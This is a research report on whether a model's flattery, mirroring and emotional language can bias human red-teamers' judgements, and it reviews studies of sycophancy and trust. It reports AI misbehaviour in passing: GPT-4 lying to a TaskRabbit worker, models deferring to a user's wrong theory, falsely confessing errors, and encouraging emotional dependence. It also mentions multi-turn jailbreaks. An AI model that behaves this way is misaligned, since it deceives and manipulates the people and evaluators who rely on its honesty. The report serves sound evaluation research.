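# Can a model's rapport bias the people who red-team it? Flattery, mirroring and judgement in long test sessions

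## Where a tester's judgement enters a red-teaming session

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI model behave badly to find its faults before others do. The name comes from the United States military, which during the Cold War had some of its own forces play the Soviet enemy in war games. Computer security borrowed the term for people who attack their own side's systems to find weak points, and AI developers borrowed it from there, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, defined the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) objects that this wording does not specify who should test, what they should look for or how they should report it.

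Much of red-teaming a language model is conversation. The tester types something, reads the reply and tries again, sometimes for hours, and then judges what the model did. But language models are often pleasant to talk to. They compliment people, pick up their phrases and use emotional language, which could bias the tester's judgement. No published experiment appears to isolate that effect in professional red-teamers. The evidence comes from ordinary AI users, research on human interviewers and lie detection, and a handful of documented model assessments, and none of it can be assumed to apply to testers.

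### Who does the testing

The people who red-team models include company staff, outside experts, contract vendors, crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) and volunteers, according to Gillespie and colleagues. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and over 2,000 volunteers attacked models at the DEFCON hacker conference that summer. In a 2022 Anthropic study, untrained crowdworkers both provoked the model and assessed its replies. Outside the companies, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models.

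The time they spend varies as much. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. Only 38 of the 228 were manual. In the rest, software carried out the attacks and no person conversed with the model.

A long session is a different thing from a fixed list of prompts. A list makes models easy to compare, because every model gets the same questions. Red teaming costs far more human effort but can turn up kinds of harm that no list yet covers, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, who describe Microsoft's practice. Some failures also appear only over several turns. A model may refuse a blunt request for bomb-making instructions and then supply them after a conversation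 that hides the purpose, as one practitioner told Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Yet 19 of their 22 interviewees worked on single prompts and only three on longer exchanges. (Most were doctoral students who build or reuse test datasets, so the proportion says little about the big laboratories.)

In a session, the tester writes the next prompt after reading the last reply, rather than taking it from a list. This matters for bias because the model's replies help to shape the test. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call the work "interactional labor" because the tester takes part in producing the material instead of only looking at it.

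### Five judgements in one afternoon

Suppose a tester has one afternoon to find out how a new chatbot treats a user in distress and whether it is truthful about its own mistakes.

A tester's judgement first enters in choosing what to probe, though instructions settle some of this in advance. Feffer and colleagues' 2026 paper calls coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". In its simulations, an AI attacker made 22,500 attempts on five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. No human testers took part, so the simulations don't measure how a person's preferences would steer the search. However, Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey describes testers on a time limit who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful output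 was easy to get there.

When a model gives a vague answer, the tester must decide whether to press or let it go. Survey interviewers face a similar choice. *Quantitative conversations* (Bell, Fahmy and Gordon, 2014) analysed recordings of 23 interviews from a British poverty survey whose interviewers had been told to stick rigidly to the script. Even so, 48% of their follow-up questions were leading. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that interviewers sometimes respond warmly to an inadequate answer to keep the interaction harmonious. The pull towards harmony may well be weaker for red-teamers because their job is adversarial, but it would be surprising if they felt none.

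Deciding when to stop is hard because models respond with some randomness. An attack that fails four times may work on the fifth, so a line of questioning has no clear end. Budgets, fatigue and managers all put pressure on testers to stop. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study of 17 practitioners in China, reports one contract tester's account of furious leaders ordering the team to halt its attacks because they wanted the defending side to win. A tester who likes the model and feels that the session has gone well has one more reason to stop.

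The tester now rates the behaviour. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI asks its outside testers for the conversation, the category of the problem, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. Testers can disagree about the risk level. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about replies that open with a refusal and then comply, and about bomb recipes that are pure fiction, and it isn't obvious whether these count as failures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that safety claims are hard to compare when evaluators answer such questions inconsistently. Wording can also affect ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes 100-point swings in the harm ratings people gave to prompts that expressed the same dangerous content in different words. That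 finding concerns wording, not a model's warmth, but if ratings shift that easily, warmth might affect them too.

Last, the tester writes the report, choosing which of several hundred exchanges to quote and how to describe what led to them. Those choices can change the story. In a well-known account of GPT-4's testing, the model hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him about being blind. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model, details that retellings usually omit.

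### Elicitation and interpretation

Choosing, pressing and stopping are part of elicitation, which is how the tester brings out the model's behaviour. The tester interprets that behaviour when rating and reporting it.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, illustrate elicitation and interpretation errors with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with its trainers, and the videos showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, which is an elicitation error. Collaborators regularly accused Francine Patterson, who called herself the "mother" of the gorilla Koko, of reading too much into its signing. That would be an interpretation error, and affection is an obvious possible cause. This history is only suggestive, because nobody measured how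 much the fondness contributed.

The two errors need different remedies. If a tester misreads a transcript, someone else can read it again, which is the idea behind blinded review (scoring by people who lack information that could sway them). A second reader can also notice leading questions, as Terrace did, but can't recover the answers to questions the tester never asked.

In a live session, a tester's interpretation of each reply affects what they ask next, and their questions affect which replies they see. For example, a tester who judges the third reply candid might drop the subject and never see a fourth reply that would have changed that judgement. A reviewer who reads the record afterwards won't see that reply either, and may sincerely agree that the model looked candid.

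### What others can check without the tester

Some findings can be checked without knowing what the tester thought of the model. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated component, and that an attacker could upload a crafted file and reach internal systems. Anyone with the file and the old version could repeat the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that traditional security flaws are usually "reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess" in severity. Working exploit code can also be checked this way, as can a forbidden instruction in the text of a reply. Checking can still be difficult. It may take a chemist to say whether a recipe for poison gas would work, and reviewers need to agree beforehand on what they are counting.

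Other findings depend on how the tester interprets the model, such as whether it is honest, whether it has stable values or says whatever suits the moment, and whether it is distressed. A transcript contains evidence on these questions but seldom settles them, partly because researchers have not agreed on what would. Summerfield and colleagues complain that much research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend) relies on researchers knowing scheming when they see it. A model that produces a threatening line may be pursuing a goal, following an instruction or playing a part that the prompt set up, and the line can look the same in all three cases.

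Testers' accounts of their own work divide in a similar way, though the same person may do both kinds of work in one afternoon. Ren and colleagues interviewed practitioners at contract firms, who spoke of simulating hackers and looking for security bugs, and practitioners inside technology companies, who described the more interpretive work of evaluating how systems and users react.

### Rapport and its neighbours

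An invented exchange shows how to separate four terms. Three hours into a session, the tester types that they are knackered and that a reference the model gave earlier looks dodgy, though the reference is genuine. The model replies, "Knackered is fair, after questions this sharp. You're right, that reference is dodgy, and I feel awful about it."

- **Mirroring** is taking on the other party's wording, tone, opinions or mood. Here it is the echo of "knackered" and "dodgy".
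- **Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. The compliment may qualify. The confession to an error that the model never made certainly does.
- **Expressed emotion** is emotional language in a model's output, such as "I feel awful", with no assumption that the model feels anything.
- **Rapport** is a felt connection between two parties to a conversation, marked by ease, attention and mutual liking. Bell and colleagues cite a similar definition for interviews between people: connection, mutual comfort and conversational ease. With a model, only the tester's side is assumed to be felt.

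The first three are things to look for in the transcript, while rapport is an effect on the tester. Either can occur without the other. Flattery can irritate a tester, and a tester can grow fond of a model that never flatters, just from working with it for hours.

Suppose the tester in the example warms to the reply, notes "owns up to its mistakes" and moves on without looking up the reference. The tester has then recorded sycophancy as honesty, on the same question set out in the brief.

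Professional testers may still be swayed by a model's rapport even though they know it is a program. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the learner communicated only by text. They were not trained testers, and distress at causing harm is different from liking, but the result is evidence against the idea that people stop reacting socially when they know the other party isn't real.

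Rapport threatens the interpretive findings more because they are harder to check. Exploit code runs or fails to run, however the tester feels about the model that wrote it. No such test exists for a verdict of "honest", and sometimes the tester's feelings are part of the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues want human testers to ask, among other things, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" If three friendly hours have made the tester more comfortable, they can give a different answer about the same output.

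Rapport can also affect findings that are checkable, because a tester has to look for them first. A tester at ease with the model may try six attacks instead of twenty, or accept a polite refusal that one more attempt would have overturned. These omissions are harder to spot than a bad rating, which others can dispute from the transcript, because there is no record of an attack that nobody tried.

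### Leniency and suspicion

Bias can make a tester too lenient or too suspicious. A tester who is too lenient judges the model better than the evidence warrants, for instance by taking an evasive answer as candid or dismissing a harmful reply as a slip. One who is too suspicious judges it worse, for instance by mistaking an ordinary error for deceit or ordinary politeness for manipulation.

Flattery seems to push testers towards leniency, but Summerfield and colleagues mostly worry that researchers will see too much misbehaviour. The ape researchers wanted to find language and saw too much of it, and people who research AI risk may do the same with the rogue behaviour that concerns them. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a study of models that cheat at chess. Its definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected, which a bad player also makes.

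Suspicion can also distort elicitation. A tester convinced that the model's friendliness is fake may keep pushing until the model plays the villain described in the questions, then report that role as its true character.

In the invented session, a suspicious tester could read the same reply about the reference and write "feigns remorse to win the tester's trust". That note would be as poorly supported as the lenient one, and this tester wouldn't have looked up the reference either. A warning about flattery might therefore make a tester too suspicious instead of too lenient, without making the judgement more accurate.

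## How models build rapport over many turns

Researchers can count instances of flattery, mirroring, self-disclosure and claims of a relationship in a transcript. They have done so almost entirely in conversations with ordinary users or with software playing a user, and they usually use another language model (an "LLM judge") to do the counting.

### Flattery and agreement

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 behaviours that can make a model seem human, including validation, empathy and claims to have feelings. A language model playing a user held 960 conversations with each of four models from 2024. Each conversation lasted five turns, with one message from each side per turn. Three LLM judges checked the replies, and a behaviour counted if two of them flagged it. Only validation of the user and the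 use of "I" and similar pronouns appeared in more than half of the replies from all four models.

Real people get plenty of praise too. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. Some of the 616 participants were in a control group that spoke to no AI. An LLM judge found enthusiastic praise for the user's insight in at least 94% of the 452 conversations. It also found sycophancy, defined here as shielding the user's opinion from any real challenge, in 98% of conversations where the model had no instructions about what to argue and in about 87% where the researchers had told it to take a side. The threshold for praise was low, since one burst in some 16 turns was enough. GPT-4o was also known for sycophancy, and OpenAI has since retired it.

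Neither study shows whether a longer history makes a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks as they would use any chatbot, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten situations from a Reddit forum, in all of which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The test follows Cheng and colleagues, who had measured how often models affirm such people. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

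Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's whole conversation, and with a "memory profile" (a summary of the student like those some chatbots keep between sessions). The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with the conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
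| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the models, the memory profile had by far the larger effect. Jain and colleagues suspect this is due more to the instruction to personalise that came with the profile than to the information in it.

For a tester, the conversation column matters more, unless the product under test has a memory feature switched on. The students' conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words, which a session of several hours could plausibly reach. The effect at that length ranges from nothing reliable to 25 points, so it seems to depend heavily on the model. (Llama's figure is the shakiest, because its replies turned to gibberish on 38% of the students' histories and the researchers dropped those.)

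Some models also became more agreeable after a long stretch of unrelated text with no information about the user. The rise was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. But the experiment compared a long history with none, so it can't show whether agreement climbs steadily or jumps after the first few exchanges.

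### Wording and opinion

Direct measurements of mirrored wording are scarce. Frantzi and colleagues used software to convert each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then tracked how far apart the two speakers were. Users drifted further from the opening of the conversation than the model did. GPT-4o moved clearly towards the user only late in conversations where it had to argue that feminism has gone too far, and the estimates for the latest turns are very uncertain. The method is also a poor test of the kind of mirroring that builds rapport, because repeating a tester's slang barely changes the meaning of a reply.

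Mirrored opinion is easier to test, commonly by asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and seeing whether the model changes it. Earlier studies that Jain and colleagues review found that models often do, and that they agree more when the user states a belief in the original question than when the user objects afterwards. If that holds in red-teaming, a tester who includes a theory about the model in a question should expect the model to agree with it.

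Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror users unprompted. Two models explained policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's chat history, and the student rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history alone made no reliable difference, but when the model could correctly guess the student's politics, its explanations moved about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%, even though most of the chat was not about politics.

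So the model needs some evidence of what testers think. Testers may never mention their politics, but the model can probably infer what they suspect from three hours of questions about deception.

The same thing happens in technical work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes the model occasionally deferring to a user's wrong theory over its own evidence. In one case, the model kept checking whether a file had "synced" after it had seen that the real problem was a wrong filename.

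### Mood

Anthropic uses LLM judges to rate the emotion a model expresses, from strongly negative to strongly positive. On Claude.ai, 40.6% of conversations with Anthropic's existing models contained positive emotion and 1.7% contained negative emotion. The positive emotion mostly followed a task that had gone well.

To study the rarer negative kind, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 play each type of difficult user in 30 conversations. Two older models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, sometimes took on a distressed user's mood and became highly emotional. They also escalated when the user wasn't distressed but kept criticising them for a mistake, beginning with an ordinary apology and growing more distressed with each turn.

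This is the clearest evidence here of expressed emotion building up over a conversation. Red-teamers return to the same error all the time, and doing so could have turned Opus 4's tone from apologetic to anguished within a few messages. Some testers would feel sorry for the model and ease off, while others might record the expressed anguish as a finding about its welfare.

Mythos Preview and the other models released after Opus 4.1 generally stayed calm and supportive in these simulations. However, even if a behaviour appeared in none of the 30 conversations, its true rate could be as high as about 10%. Anthropic did see Mythos Preview mirror users' sadness during training, with lines such as "I feel sad about your situation".

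### Self-disclosure

A model discloses something about itself when it describes its own feelings, history or habits, whether or not the description could be true. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the model copes with discomfort, and the model answers, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths".

For nine of the study's 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. This shows that one-question tests miss many of these behaviours, but it doesn't show that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had the same small chance of appearing in each of five turns, about 80% of first appearances would still come after the first turn.

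Another result from Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence of a build-up. The model was more likely to show one of these behaviours if its previous reply had shown one, especially if it had claimed to have feelings or a body. The model may be staying consistent with what it has already written, but the same pattern would appear if some topics invite this sort of talk throughout.

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether such talk builds rapport. Participants discussed a real career worry with GPT-4o, and the researchers analysed data from 170 of them, in three groups. One group talked to the ordinary model. Another talked to a model that added brief, generic disclosures, such as "I've felt that too". The third talked to a model with an invented life story built around the participant's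 own worry. For example, a computer science student anxious about finding work might talk to a model posing as a graduate who had struggled to break into AI research.

The generic disclosures had little effect. Agreement with the statement "I feel a bond between this virtual agent and myself" averaged 2.9 out of 7 for the ordinary model, 3.3 with generic disclosures and 4.3 with the life story. Ratings of how relevant the agent felt were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.8, respectively. Five of the six rapport questions showed a reliable upward trend across the groups.

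Participants who talked to the persona with a life story were also more likely to share something personal straight after the model had done so (62% of the time, compared with 25% otherwise). Yet their messages were on average slightly less personal than those of the other groups, so the persona seems to have affected when people opened up more than how much.

Participants in the last group had also picked their persona from a list of five, which may have inflated their ratings, and a bond score of 4.3 is barely above the middle of the scale. Still, the experiment suggests that self-disclosure builds rapport when it fits the listener's situation. Few testers will meet a model with an invented biography unless they are testing a companion app. But after several hours, an ordinary model has plenty of information about the tester that it can use to tailor its remarks.

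### Claims of relationship

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user grows attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a recently widowed retiree, who each began with an ordinary request or small talk. Each conversation then followed one of five trajectories: the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, showed it affection, depended on it in place of friends and their own judgement, did all three, or did none of these as a control. Running each combination five times on eight models produced 800 transcripts of up to 12 turns. LLM judges scored every reply on seven signals from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

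Under combined pressure, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting human qualities rose by an average of 0.34 points a turn, and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 0.29. GPT-5's score stayed flat, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 either held steady or became slightly firmer. In its ninth turn with a dependent user, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

Averaged over all five trajectories, scores ran from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. A second judge, GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order, so the ranking is fairly reliable even though Claude played the user, Claude did the main scoring and Claude models came out best. The individual scores are not reliable, because the two judges agreed much less about the size of the effects. The highest score was seven times the lowest according to Claude and 2.4 times the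 lowest according to GPT-5.2, and the judges reached different verdicts on 10 of the 24 main comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control.

Singh and colleagues instructed the simulated user to keep escalating no matter how the model replied. Their benchmark mostly measures how readily a model goes along with a bond that the user proposes. Testers seldom propose one on their own behalf, though they do play lonely or dependent users when the brief requires it.

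Singh and colleagues cite research on models' internal activity which found that a model moves away from its usual assistant character when a vulnerable user makes emotional disclosures or when someone presses it to reflect on its own nature. The second finding may also matter for red-teaming, because a tester investigating honesty or distress may press a model in this way for hours.

### How training could produce these habits

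A model can do all of this without aiming to influence a tester. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on human approval. In the standard method, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second model learns from their choices to score replies, and developers train the first model to produce replies that score highly.

Suppose two replies are equally accurate and people pick the warmer one 55 times in 100. In the usual formula, the odds of choosing reply A over reply B are e^(r_A − r_B), where r is a reply's score, so the warmer reply scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. That lead is small, but training pushes the model towards higher-scoring replies and doesn't stop when 55% of replies are warm. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, but within that limit a slight preference among raters can make most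 replies warm. Agreement could spread the same way if raters mark down replies that correct them.

Those habits could easily carry over to testing. Anthropic hires crowdworkers both to choose between its models' replies and to attack the models, so a model's red-teamers may closely resemble the people whose approval shaped it.

Some mirroring may begin in pretraining. Written replies tend to match the tone of the text they answer, and a model trained to predict text would learn to do the same.

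The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In CoMPASS, large and small models from the same company resembled each other more than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the later stages of training, though companies also differ in other ways, including the text they first train their models on. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the companies' training discouraged models from talking about having a childhood or family but encouraged friendliness. Flattery can also appear when a developer doesn't want it. Frantzi and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, having found that it had unintentionally made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

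Llama 4 Scout's behaviour after unrelated text also looks more like habit than strategy, since that text contained nothing about the user to exploit. This evidence doesn't rule out deliberate flattery. The distinction may matter little for the tester's judgement, because a compliment can influence it whether or not it is deliberate.

### Newer models

Training can also reduce these habits, and it seems to have done so in Anthropic's models. The calmer replies to distressed users are one sign. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6.

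Anthropic ran its open-source auditing tool on an early version of Mythos Preview and on competitors' models, using scorers from three companies. The early version ranked best or near best on measures that included sycophancy. A clinical psychiatrist also assessed Mythos Preview, but the tool's scores come from automated conversations without a human tester.

Newer models are not always less inclined to bond, though. In CoMPASS, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.82 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.80. Grok 4.1 Fast scored lower than its predecessor, but its 0.82 was still about twice GPT-5's 0.40.

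A model could stop praising bad ideas and still maintain rapport through a three-hour session. Anthropic's audit scores warmth separately from sycophancy. It lists warmth among the model's character traits and defines it as a positive attitude towards the user, including during disagreement.

Reducing sycophancy could also go too far. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A tester who spends an afternoon with that model may become irritated and judge it more harshly than it deserves.

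## How flattery and warmth change people's judgement of a model

Flattery can change what people think of a model and of themselves. Experiments on ordinary users have measured both effects, but the first matters more here because a tester's job is to judge the model. After a short conversation, people rate a model about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when it takes their side. However, part of that gap seems to come from people rating a model lower when it disagrees with them, and very heavy flattery lowers ratings.

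### Taking the user's side

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, approved of something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature on a document.

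Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that the human replies in this comparison came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue. In their own experiment, a model and ordinary people gave advice on the same decision. The model affirmed the other person's plan in 87% of conversations and the human advisers did so in 47%, so Reddit users' tendency to argue doesn't fully explain the difference.

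Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their hypotheses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a single reply that took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

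After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving model rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their trust in its ability was 0.43 points higher, their trust in its integrity 0.45 points higher, and their wish to use it again 0.61 points higher. Across the three experiments, the approving replies scored roughly 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, people's wish to use the model again was 13% higher.

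The effect on people's view of themselves was larger. In the live conversations, people's belief that they were "in the right" rose by about one point, and their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by half a point. Testers don't usually ask a model about their own behaviour, so most of this effect may not apply to them.

Of these ratings, integrity is the closest to a tester's verdict of "honest". A difference of half a point would seldom turn a clear failure into a pass, but it could change the result in a borderline case. Participants also often called the approving models "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed their views. The hypothetical tester who wrote "owns up to its mistakes" made the same error.

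Testers know that they are talking to a program, and it is often a friendly one. The experiments varied both factors. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but its approval swayed their view of the conflict just as much. A warm, human-like tone did not change the reply's influence either. Approval also raised participants' trust in the model's integrity, but less so when the tone was warm.

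These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show whether people were rewarding approval or punishing disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a second call to the model to remove approving language from its replies. Compared with that neutral version, 391 people found a sycophantic one better at making them feel cared for (by 0.54 standard deviations) and valued (by 0.73), but they did not find its information any better. A standard deviation is the typical distance of one person's score from the average, and half of one is a moderate effect.

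In another of these experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which. Just over half (54.6%) wanted to continue with the sycophantic one and tended to say it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Approval therefore appeals to people more than the mere absence of criticism does, mostly because it makes them feel understood. That feeling is close to what this report calls rapport.

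### Warmth and competence

A model can be warm without flattering anyone. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a model's warmth separately from its competence. Their 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, had just over 2,000 interactions with Google's Gemini 2.0. About half of the participants used versions with minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. The rest used versions that varied in empathy.

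Competence affected trust far more than warmth did. Trust was 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most competent version than for the least competent, but only 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. Almost all of the gain from warmth came between the coldest and medium versions. Warmth also made the model seem more human, adding 1.3 points to that rating, while competence had no reliable effect on it.

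In the empathy results, versions that showed an understanding of the user's feelings gained about half a point of trust, while versions that claimed to share those feelings gained none, although they seemed more human. A reply such as "I feel awful about it" may therefore do little for a model's credibility but could still affect a tester's judgement of whether the model is distressed.

The comparison between warmth and competence depends on how much the researchers varied each one. A deliberately incompetent chatbot is easy to distrust, but testers at the big laboratories rarely test one. If all their models are highly competent, warmth could explain more of the variation in their trust than it did in this experiment.

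### The cost of disagreeing

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They instructed the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They instructed two sycophantic personas, one mild and one extreme, to validate the user. The fourth, a baseline, had no special instructions.

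Each persona first answered factual questions and had its answers repeatedly challenged. By the end, the objective persona was right 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the mild sycophant 45% and the extreme sycophant 9%.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 3.66 on average for respectfulness and the extreme sycophant 4.47. They were least satisfied with the objective persona and trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26), even though it was far better at sticking to correct answers.

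The two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline on any of these ratings, so the extra flattery seems not to have helped. The baseline was already agreeable, siding with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time in tests where an impartial model would score about 50%. In a second experiment, 198 people used the personas' feedback to revise emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever persona gave the feedback.

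*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) found a similar drop in trust, from an average of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot to 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in their experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Their instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, and participants may have objected only to the tone. Still, the result is worrying for red-teaming because testers challenge correct answers all the time. They may see a model that stands firm as stubborn and one that gives way as open-minded, and so give the more truthful model the worse report.

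### When people notice flattery

There is good evidence that people see through flattery when it is heavy enough. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote AI replies to descriptions of conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic", which glorified the user's view. About 500 people rated replies to personal conflicts and another 500 rated replies to conflicts at work.

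Participants could tell the levels apart, and perceived sycophancy rose most between polite support and open praise. Trust was low for critical replies, highest for neutral or mildly supportive ones, and lower again when praise became excessive. Ratings of competence followed the same pattern. The fall at excessive praise was especially clear in work conflicts, which are closer to what testers do than a quarrel with a friend.

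The exception was warmth in conflicts over personal relationships, where the most extreme flattery made the model seem warmer again. These participants were also reading about invented conflicts, and flattery may be harder to spot in a real conversation, when it is about you.

People may recognise flattery by its compliments. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied compliments and agreement separately. When a complimentary model shifted its position towards the user's, people found it less authentic and trusted it less. When a model with a neutral tone did the same, they trusted it more. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone reduced the trust gained through approval.

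If so, a tester should worry less about obvious, annoying praise like "what a brilliant question" than about a model that keeps a serious tone and gradually comes to agree with the tester's theory. That gradual agreement can look like good reasoning.

People also lose trust in a model when it agrees with something they can tell is false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose model went along with factual errors chose to trust it only 58% of the time and reported less trust in it afterwards. This reaction protects people only when they have a fact to check, and a tester judging whether a model has stable values doesn't have one.

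### Ratings and choices

People can rate a model highly without changing what they do. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The experimenters promised to carry out the winner's decision, so real money was at stake.

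People rated the model far above the human advisers. The gap was 0.92 standard deviations for trustworthiness and 0.89 for the quality of the advice. They also thought it more sycophantic. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be chance. (The experiment wasn't large enough to rule out a modest effect.)

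It is also unclear how much of the model's popularity was due to flattery, because the model wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. But participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, whether the adviser was a model or a person. This is only a correlation, but if sycophancy does make a model seem less manipulative, it would be a serious problem in red-teaming, where testers often have to judge whether a model is manipulative.

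In a larger study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an ordinary model, talked to a more sycophantic one or had no conversation before deciding.

The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the model would push them apart. The more sycophantic version still brought people closer together, but by less, and they found it less useful and less enjoyable.

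In Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation, people expect some flattery from a model and discount it, so they can still learn from what it tells them, but they are misled when the flattery exceeds what they are used to. An experienced tester should have a good sense of how much to discount flattery from familiar models. But testers often assess new models, which may flatter more or differently.

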